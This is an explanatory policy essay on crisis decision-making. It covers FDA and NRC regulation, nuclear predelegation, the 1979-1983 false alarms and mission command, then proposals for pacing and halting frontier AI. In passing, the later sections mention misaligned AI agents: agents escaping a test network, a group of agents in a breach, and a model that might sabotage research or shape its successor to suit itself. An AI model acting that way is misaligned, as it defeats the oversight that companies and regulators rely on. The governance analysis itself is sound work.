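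Both systems developed piecemeal, often after disasters. Congress required proof that drugs were safe in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, and added the emergency route in 2004. Private companies could build nuclear reactors from 1954, but much of the system for handling emergencies dates from after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At the time of the accident, 41 states had nuclear emergency plans, but the NRC had formally agreed to the plans of only 11, and Pennsylvania was not one of them.

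An AI regulator in the United States would start without three things that drug or nuclear regulators rely on. The first is **licensing**. Besides delaying the start of operations, a license lets the regulator set operating limits and suspend the license when a company breaches them.

AI companies also lack **resident inspectors**. In 1979, NRC inspectors reached Three Mile Island at about 10:30 a.m., more than six hours after the accident began. The NRC then expanded a recent program that stationed inspectors at plants full time. METR's staff inside Anthropic are the closest equivalent, but they are not backed by a regulator that can order a halt.

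The lack of **agreed measurements** in AI is harder to remedy. Doctors can count deaths in a trial and engineers can measure temperature and radiation, but AI evaluators have no settled unit. People can also mishandle sound measurements. The NRC's staff misused the 1,200-millirem figure, and managers at the plant dismissed accurate temperature readings because other sensors gave conflicting ones.

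Many reactor limits concern whether protections are working rather than how dangerous the reactor is at that moment, and AI regulators could start with similar limits. An AI license could require a company to pause its agents if their monitoring fails and is not restored within an hour. An inspector could verify compliance using timestamped logs. This check would not show whether a new model could help someone make a virus, so the regulator would still need capability tests for decisions about training and release.

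### Delay, incumbents and what licensing can miss

Critics of approval systems argue that regulators count the harm from products they wrongly allow and overlook the harm from products they hold back. Roughly 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 during the FDA's three-week review. Authorization on the first day would have saved only a small share of them, because doses were scarce and protection took weeks to develop, but even a small share is a real loss. A review is worth its delay if

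chance of catching a harmful product × harm avoided > benefit lost per month × months of review

Suppose a review has a 2% chance of catching a product that would kill 10,000 people, and 100 people die for each month of delay. The review would save an expected 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 lives. A six-month review does more harm than good because 600 people would die during the delay. A three-week review is worthwhile if it is equally reliable, since about 70 would die. The vaccine's reviewers came close to matching the reliability of a longer review because they had prepared. The FDA acted on hydroxychloroquine before it had a trial that could have caught the mistake.

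The NRC's current leaders accept much of the criticism. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, chairman Ho Nieh promises to remove "unnecessary conservatism" through a proposal that could save the industry as much as $1.86 billion. The agency is also trying to meet licensing deadlines set by a 2025 executive order. A rule it finalized in October 2026 lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). This saves time without giving up evidence if applicants identify how their reactor differs from the demonstration reactor, as the rule requires.

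Other changes reduce the scrutiny itself. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November rule that focuses the NRC's independent expert committee on novel or safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman supports the rule, but someone has to judge early what counts as novel, and AI companies have used the same kind of judgment to exempt models from full review. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that the NRC has also proposed dropping a principle that has kept radiation exposure to a minimum for 50 years.

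Approval also favors established companies. If it costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion spends 0.1% of its money on it, while a startup with $100 million spends 20%. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by requiring licenses only for the most capable models, which few startups can afford to build. The exemption for other models would need regular review, because cheaper training methods may allow startups to build models with dangerous abilities. Established companies may also have more influence over the rules, which an exemption doesn't fix.

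The objection to prior approval is strongest for products whose faults a company can quickly repair. It is weaker for lasting harms, such as those from thalidomide, which the FDA kept off the US market because one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence. For AI, the case for prior approval is therefore strongest for a few irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

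Licensing can also distract a regulator from its other work. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it had neglected overall safety. The damaged reactor had passed its licensing review and had been in commercial operation for only three months when the accident happened. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license the next plant without resolving it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by approving each new model while the same question about monitoring went unanswered.

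## Nuclear launch authority and military mission command

A US president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles and could not call them back after a mistaken launch, whereas a reactor operator who shuts down a plant by mistake can usually restart it. Military planners have spent decades working out which decisions leaders can safely delegate in advance, and to whom.

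### Less than ten minutes

A nuclear missile from the other side of the world would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a closer submarine would take about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. A warning crew in Colorado would have three minutes to judge whether the alarm was real, according to Welna (2017). Launching a response would also take time, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

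This limit applies only to the choice of whether to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. Submarines at sea are hard to find and could retaliate much later. In 1979, White House military aide William Odom argued against launching quickly on electronic warnings. He considered the warning systems "just not good enough" and thought US missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Winnefeld (2019) proposes a delayed response option in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*.

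Waiting to launch would give the president more time to decide, which may be safer than trying to decide faster. The argument for keeping the option to launch quickly is that it deters attack. An enemy that expected the missiles to still be in their silos when its warheads arrived would have more reason to strike first.

### The always/never problem

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, and never to go off by accident or without a proper order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Many measures that help achieve one goal make the other harder to achieve. If more officers can launch, an enemy is less likely to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but one of those officers is more likely to launch wrongly.

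In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third aim, civilian control, which can conflict with the other two. A civilian leader who insists on approving every use may be dead or out of contact when the decision has to be made.

Countries strike this balance differently. According to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, researchers distinguish "assertive" systems, which keep control at the top, from "delegative" ones, and some countries may switch between them as a crisis develops. Arceneaux's *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line.

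### What Eisenhower's commanders could do

President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with the problem partly through predelegation, which means giving someone authority in advance for emergencies when the leader may be unreachable or too slow. In the mid-1950s he approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defense of US territory. He issued a broader authorization on May 22, 1957, and approved detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

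The instructions went to a few of the most senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command (which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles) and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that could justify it:

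- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an attack from the air on a major US force
- a major assault on an area abroad where major US forces were stationed
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a 1957 draft that also limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use immediately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* specified a procedure for confirming a nuclear attack on the United States and instructed the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

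Eisenhower worked on the wording himself, so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". But apart from mentioning missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces abroad. If Soviet-led troops had overrun American units in West Germany with tanks, the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking.

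### Secrecy and later presidents

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might restrict American nuclear weapons or try to expel US forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. Scholars learned of the policy in the early 1980s, but the Pentagon released no details until 1998, and parts of the instructions were still secret when Burr published them.

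Secrecy kept allies from objecting, but it also meant almost nobody could check whether the commanders and the president understood the instructions the same way. General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He was describing a first strike, but the instructions allowed for a response to an attack.

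Predelegation continued after Eisenhower, and by Feaver and Geers' account, up to seven commanders had the authority at various times between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. By 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or was missing. Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond to only one of the two countries, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

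The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the arrangements in 1976. The public doesn't know whether any remain.

No commander used the authority, but that is weak evidence that delegating it was safe. If each of seven commanders had a 0.1% chance per year of using it wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful use over the 17 years from 1959 to 1976 would have been 1 − 0.999¹¹⁹, or about 11%. Even with that much risk, there would have been no wrongful use about nine times out of ten.

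Feaver and Geers consider predelegation better than the legal line of succession, which could move too slowly if an attack killed several officials at once. Predelegation is also cheap, and it lets the president set the limits and take back control once communications return. Its main weakness is its dependence on the commanders' integrity. A commander who may act alone must be able to issue an order that looks valid to everyone below, so the crews carrying it out could not recognize an abuse.

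### Locks, letters and a semi-automatic system

Electronic locks called permissive action links prevent anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. They reduce the risk of unauthorized use but conflict with predelegation. A commander who lacks the code can't act after losing contact with the president, but giving commanders the code in advance means the lock no longer restrains them.

British prime ministers write a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine, with instructions for a nuclear war. The letter stays in a safe and is later destroyed, presumably unread. This lets the prime minister decide calmly and keeps the decision under civilian control, but the prime minister has to decide without knowing who would attack or why.

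The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Perimeter troubled Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, because it combined so much automation with so few people. But a leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival.

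### The false alarms

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported several attacks that were not happening.

| Date | What the warning system showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | One missile from a submarine, due to land off Oregon | Held a conference call but did not bring in top leaders |
| November 9, 1979 | A mass attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles | Sent up ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane, without the president |
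| June 3, 1980 | 2, then 200 submarine missiles, and later 2,020 land-based ones | Started bomber engines; a command plane took off in the Pacific |
| June 6, 1980 | 2,000 land-based missiles | Started bomber engines again |
| September 26, 1983 (Soviet) | Five American missiles | Reported a false alarm |

Odom was on the October call at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he wrote that hearing about the missile made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Under the procedures, the duty officer should have called in the defense secretary and other leaders. The officer held back because only one of three radars had reported the missile and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom noted that he could have connected the president instantly, but only to uncertain data, so faster escalation would not have made the problem easier to solve.

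In November 1979, a simulated attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks. Within a minute, officers elsewhere noticed that the display did not match the data they were getting directly from satellites and radars. They ruled out an attack in under six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

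The June alarms came from a failing 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent other command centers a count of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the line worked. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. Brown explained in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that NORAD's own screen used a different route and showed nothing.

### What human judgment added

In each American case, people checked the alarm against a second source and found that the two disagreed. This worked because the sources were separate. If every screen had taken its figures from the faulty computer, officers would have had much less reason to doubt them.

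Human judgment also had limits. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs June 3 minute by minute. NORAD gave an all-clear three minutes after the first false display. Eleven minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer still convened a conference. Ten minutes after that, the officer raised it to a more serious level, although the command posts were by then convinced that the data were wrong, and the Pacific command plane took off in response. The conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began, longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive.

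Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate, and their *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) accepted that raising the level of the conference was a way to end the incident and inform everyone. According to the 2023 reconstruction, this is too generous, and the checklists were to blame. Officers had one procedure for a threat and another for no threat, but none for a display they didn't trust. On June 6, bomber crews started their engines again even though everyone knew the system had just failed.

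Repeated false alarms can also teach people to ignore a real one, and Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent that. The lowest level of missile conference took place 1,500 to 2,000 times a year in 1979 and 1980, so an officer could go through thousands of them without encountering an attack.

### How far the records support the stories

Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, told the most famous story about these alarms. According to Gates, Odom woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call canceled the alarm.

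The National Security Archive dated the call to November 9, 1979, but the 2023 reconstruction links it to June 3, 1980, when the alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. Brown did not mention the call in his report on the November alarm. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the story may combine more than one alarm. The account is therefore poor evidence of how close Carter came to having to decide.

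Officials also disagreed about the danger. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a State Department official wrote that the computer was only a "burglar alarm" with no direct role in retaliation, and that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. The official was right that a false display could not launch anything by itself, but Brown's more detailed timeline gives 33 and 17 minutes for the two alerts, so the official understated how long people were responding. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis, when officers would have been more inclined to believe them.

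The central facts of the 1983 story are better established. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight, at a time of high tension over new American missiles in Europe. His computer reported an attack, and he told his superiors that the report was false, apparently reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

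Petrov, who is often said to have saved the world, did not have the power to launch. The computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and several command centers above him would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time also called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. His superiors would therefore probably have recognized the error or waited. Still, nobody can know how they would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack, and Petrov could not have known at the time.

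### Mission command

Eisenhower wanted his commanders to be "of one mind" about the letter and spirit of his instructions. He understood that no list of conditions could cover every case. Armies address the same difficulty more broadly through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates choose the means.

For example, an officer might order a captain to hold a bridge until Tuesday so that refugees can cross the river. If the bridge collapses, the captain knows to look for another crossing. If the order were only to put two platoons on the north bank, the captain would keep them there even after the bridge collapsed.

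Mission command developed in Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, reformers wanted officers who could act without waiting for detailed orders. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, directed armies spread too widely for a single commander to watch. He taught that an order should contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves.

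At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian general acted on his own initiative and attacked hills that he thought the French were abandoning, but an entire French corps was holding them. Neighboring commanders heard the guns and hurried to help without orders, and the Prussians won, with nearly 5,000 casualties. Moltke had not wanted this early battle, which disrupted his plan to trap the French.

The US Army's 2019 manual on mission command, ADP 6-0, lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Several of these take years to build. Subordinates need enough training to make sound choices, knowledge of what neighboring units are doing, and trust that their superiors will not punish a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

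An accident in April 1994 showed what can happen without shared understanding. Two US fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were using a different radio frequency and the wrong identification code for the area, and controllers in a nearby radar plane did not warn the pilots. Everyone knew the mission was to protect the area, but the Army and Air Force crews were following different procedures.

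Better communications can weaken mission command by tempting leaders to interfere. Feaver and Geers point out that President Barack Obama watched the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's hideout in real time, and that the White House had the technical means to give orders, though as far as is known it gave none.

An AI company could use mission command with the staff who watch its agents. A checklist tells them how to handle failures that somebody foresaw. A statement of intent could add that agents must stay inside the test network, and that staff should stop any test in which they can't explain how an agent got out. Such an instruction might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026. But it would work only if staff had practiced stopping tests and believed managers would support them after a false alarm.

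### Delegating a launch and delegating a halt

Under the rule for stopping without asking, almost no alarm justifies letting a junior officer order a nuclear launch, because a mistaken launch would do so much harm, whereas a needless halt may waste an hour's work. A commander with predelegated authority and an engineer with an off switch can both act without permission, but usually only the engineer can undo a mistake.

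US nuclear forces already divided decisions this way. In 1980, a duty controller at Strategic Air Command could send bomber crews to their planes and have them start the engines without waiting for a conference, but a launch required the president's authorization. On June 3, the controller sent the crews and had them start the engines within about two minutes, while the data were still ambiguous, and the crews later shut the engines down.

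Feaver and Geers draw a similar line for cyberattacks. They would let military operators block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, but would require reliable identification of the attacker before any significant retaliation. They also find predelegation easier to justify for defensive nuclear weapons than for offensive ones, because defensive missiles would have only a short time to stop incoming bombers and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada rather than enemy territory.

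A reversible step, such as starting bomber engines, can provoke an irreversible response before the crews shut them down. After the November alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and raise their alert level in turn, and one official would not rule it out.

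### How reversible is a halt in AI training?

Engineers can resume a paused training run from saved progress, but stopping an agent can cause more problems. If it is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, stopping it could leave both systems unusable, so engineers would need a tested way to bring such jobs to a safe state.

A company that halts training could later resume with the same model, but the lost time is harder to recover because rivals may keep working. If the company is 90 days ahead of its closest rival, a three-day halt would use up about 3% of its lead, and a six-week halt would use up about 47%.

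A long halt could make the world less safe if a careless rival took the lead. It could also discourage the next halt, since investors and staff would remember the losses. These are serious objections to a company stopping alone for months, but they barely apply to a stop of a few hours.

The loss from a longer halt is also easy to overstate. A halt usually covers one run or one model, and researchers can move to other work, as OpenAI's researchers did in August 2026 when the company restricted GPT-6 Astra. A company that falls behind can catch up by learning from what its rivals publish. A lead also helps with safety only if the company would have used the extra time for safety work. Losing half a lead is a real setback, but unlike a mistaken nuclear launch, it is one the company can recover from.

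The power to halt should therefore depend on how long the halt lasts. Suppose that waiting would add a loss of 100 if the problem is real. If a needless halt would cause a loss of 1, halting is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. If a needless halt would cause a loss of 50, that chance must be above one in three. A person on duty could reasonably stop a run for several hours on a weak signal, while a stop of several weeks should need stronger evidence and a senior decision. Renewals should count toward the length of a halt, so that the person on duty can't turn a short halt into a long one by renewing it every morning.

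Eisenhower's time limit would have to work differently for an engineer's authority to halt a run. His commanders lost their authority to use nuclear weapons once they could reach the president. An engineer who reaches an executive should also hand over the decision, but the run should stay stopped until the executive decides. If the halt expired automatically, a possibly dangerous run would restart whenever the executive was slow to decide.

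Executives are also better placed than engineers to deal with rivals. An engineer can judge whether an agent has left its test environment, but can't find out whether a competitor would agree to stop too, or ask a government to arrange for both to stop.

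## Proposals to slow research or speed up decisions

A company that halts for more than a few days has to worry about its rivals, so by mid-2026 many people in the industry wanted a way to slow down together. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

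Company leaders made a stronger appeal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Other company leaders soon joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not.

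Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how to implement pacing. Some proposals lengthen the decision window by slowing research, while others shorten decision latency by preparing people to act sooner.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's trial

On November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a set administrative process. This would make secret or arbitrary decisions harder than they were under the June export order.

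The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to competition and investor pressure. Amodei replied that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

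### What reviewers could do with the time

The hypothetical round of safety tests described earlier took 20 days, or 35 if testers found a serious fault. A 14-day wait would end before the tests finished in either case, while a 60-day wait would leave the company at least 25 days to study the results and decide what to do.

A fixed waiting period before internal deployment expires whether or not anyone has decided, so if the reviewers are late, the default is to start using the model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that the wait could instead last until the company meets some condition. That would give slow reviewers time to finish, but a fixed period is much easier to enforce, because the company and its reviewers might argue over whether a condition had been met.

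In annawang's preferred version, a company files a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, which starts a waiting period. Until it ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing, although they can keep training it. The waiting period might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90. The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements.

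An auditor would also need to know what the company's computers were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could secretly use the new model on unmonitored chips.

### Caps on computing power for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publicly account for how they use their chips. Each company would log every job, classify it by whether it helped make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. It would then move computing power away from capability research. In their example, that research falls from 64% of computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

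Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested tighter limits in August. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for anything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to judge which projects were really about safety, because a company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

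Cheating is the main difficulty. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to mislead the auditor could defeat their basic method. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is two-fifths more.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a cap on research compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has more lasting benefits. They would combine the two if politics allowed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues observe that a waiting period also delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

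*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that cutting capability research is essential. Its economic model compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it provides little evidence about a slowdown lasting many years. The percentages also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and nobody can yet measure this well.

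### Pausing together after a failed test

Under coordinated pausing, one company's dangerous test result would stop work at several. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe the steps:

1. Companies test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A company whose model fails pauses certain research.
3. The other companies learn of the result and pause related research.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
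5. Companies resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or required by law, or it could rely on one auditor for all the companies. Because participants would pause together, none would fall behind another, as a company pausing alone might. But pauses could be frequent. If each of five companies independently had a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, the chance of at least one pause would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

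Competitors who agree to restrict their work may also break antitrust law, an obstacle Alaga and Schuett emphasize. Amodei similarly says in his September essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Even a legal agreement could discourage testing, because a company that looked hard for a dangerous ability would risk halting its own work and everyone else's.

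### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several of these measures would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's figures for Amodei's proposals. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

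| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | Stays in force as AI progress accelerates | The same milestones: about 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
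| 60-day wait, by Gould and Bostock | Research continues with earlier models | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 14-day wait, by Gould and Bostock | Research continues with earlier models | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | Rapid self-reinforcing progress: about a year |

Waiting periods have modest effects because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the old model makes research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.4 times as fast. Over a 60-day wait, researchers make 120 days of ordinary progress instead of 144. Once they have the new model, they can make up the missing 24 days in 10. The losses grow when the rule applies to one model after another.

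Lifland calls the waiting-period figures highly uncertain. They are the middle values of wide ranges, and the assumption that the rule covers every small improvement is generous. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure rough. All the estimates come from one group's work, so their agreement is weak evidence. That group's forecasting model had also failed to predict the recent acceleration.

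The length of a delay is also an incomplete measure of its benefits. Amodei said the pretraining delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those fixes could matter more than slowing progress by two or three days, although the company might have made many of them anyway.

### Deciding in advance

Extra time is useful only if somebody decides before it runs out. A company can shorten deliberation by committing in advance to a trigger, a condition that sets off a stop, a review or a report. This lets the company settle how it will respond before a particular model and its expected revenue are at stake.

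The details of a threshold matter most when a result is close to it. Anthropic's threshold for research speed is twice the earlier pace. In November, METR published an estimate of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval that reached 2.8. A company that acted when the best estimate reached 2 would not have to respond to this result, but one that acted when the top of the interval reached 2 would. A company that hasn't chosen between these rules will have to argue about them after the result arrives.

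Governments could set triggers too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest that outside assessors might eventually enforce a limit on risk, such as keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But a 1% monthly risk comes to about 11% over a year, and assessors have no reliable way to tell 1% from 3%.

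Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on judgments of whether a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of doing great harm is safe, so auditors under pressure might approve dangerous models anyway. Waiting until the danger is close is also risky when it is uncertain whether slowing down will work. Westover would rather start slowing down now, for instance by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. That rule requires far less judgment, but it would also delay the use of models that turned out to be harmless.

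A company can also weaken a trigger when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it replaced its 2023 commitment to pause. Requiring 90 days' notice before loosening a trigger would at least prevent executives from doing so in the week of a bad result.

For faster emergencies, a standing procedure could give a duty officer the authority to order a stop. If each officer worked no more than five eight-hour shifts a week, a company would need at least five officers to cover all 21 shifts. The officers would need working controls for every computing cluster, a list of people to call, and protection from punishment after a false alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts comes close to this arrangement, although it relies on several teams.

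Like trading halts, these procedures need regular tests. An AI company could start an unannounced exercise at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, with the chief executive out of reach, and time each stage from the alert until the last agent stops. The company might find that the officer lacks permission to shut down one of the clusters.

Emergency procedures sometimes have to permit action instead of stopping it. If a harmful model is already causing damage, a company might need a new model immediately to counter it. Under Annawang's waiting period, an auditor could approve one named version early for that purpose only. The body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the approval within a fixed number of days.

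Governments could agree in advance to hold an international convention when AI reached a set threshold, such as a threefold research speed-up. They could settle who would attend, who would declare the threshold reached and how soon the meeting would start, though not its outcome. If delegates took two weeks to gather and two weeks to negotiate, research at triple speed would advance as far as it ordinarily does in 84 days, unless the agreement also required companies to pause. The United States and China would need a way to exchange warnings before any such meeting. Amodei welcomed the White House's recent steps toward an incident hotline with China.

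### AI advice to decision-makers

AI advisers could help most where a decision depends on facts scattered through a company's records. During the June 2026 alert at OpenAI, a model with access to old incident notes might have found that another team had seen agents using the same message board in May, and the on-call staff could have checked this in minutes.

Advice on whether a safety plan is good is harder to check. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing over 92 pairs would match 50% on average and usually between 40% and 60%, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance.

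Newer models did no better in a November rerun. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test can't rank advisers precisely, because it is small and even people often disagreed with the experts, but it gives boards good reason not to let a model decide which safety research to trust.

Asking several models would help only a little. If three advisers were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 65% of the time. Models trained on similar data probably share many of their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

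### The case for a longer stop

Lifland thinks people will need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to slow down, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

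Others want companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down slightly is not enough. If people will lose control after six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without waiting for its competitors.

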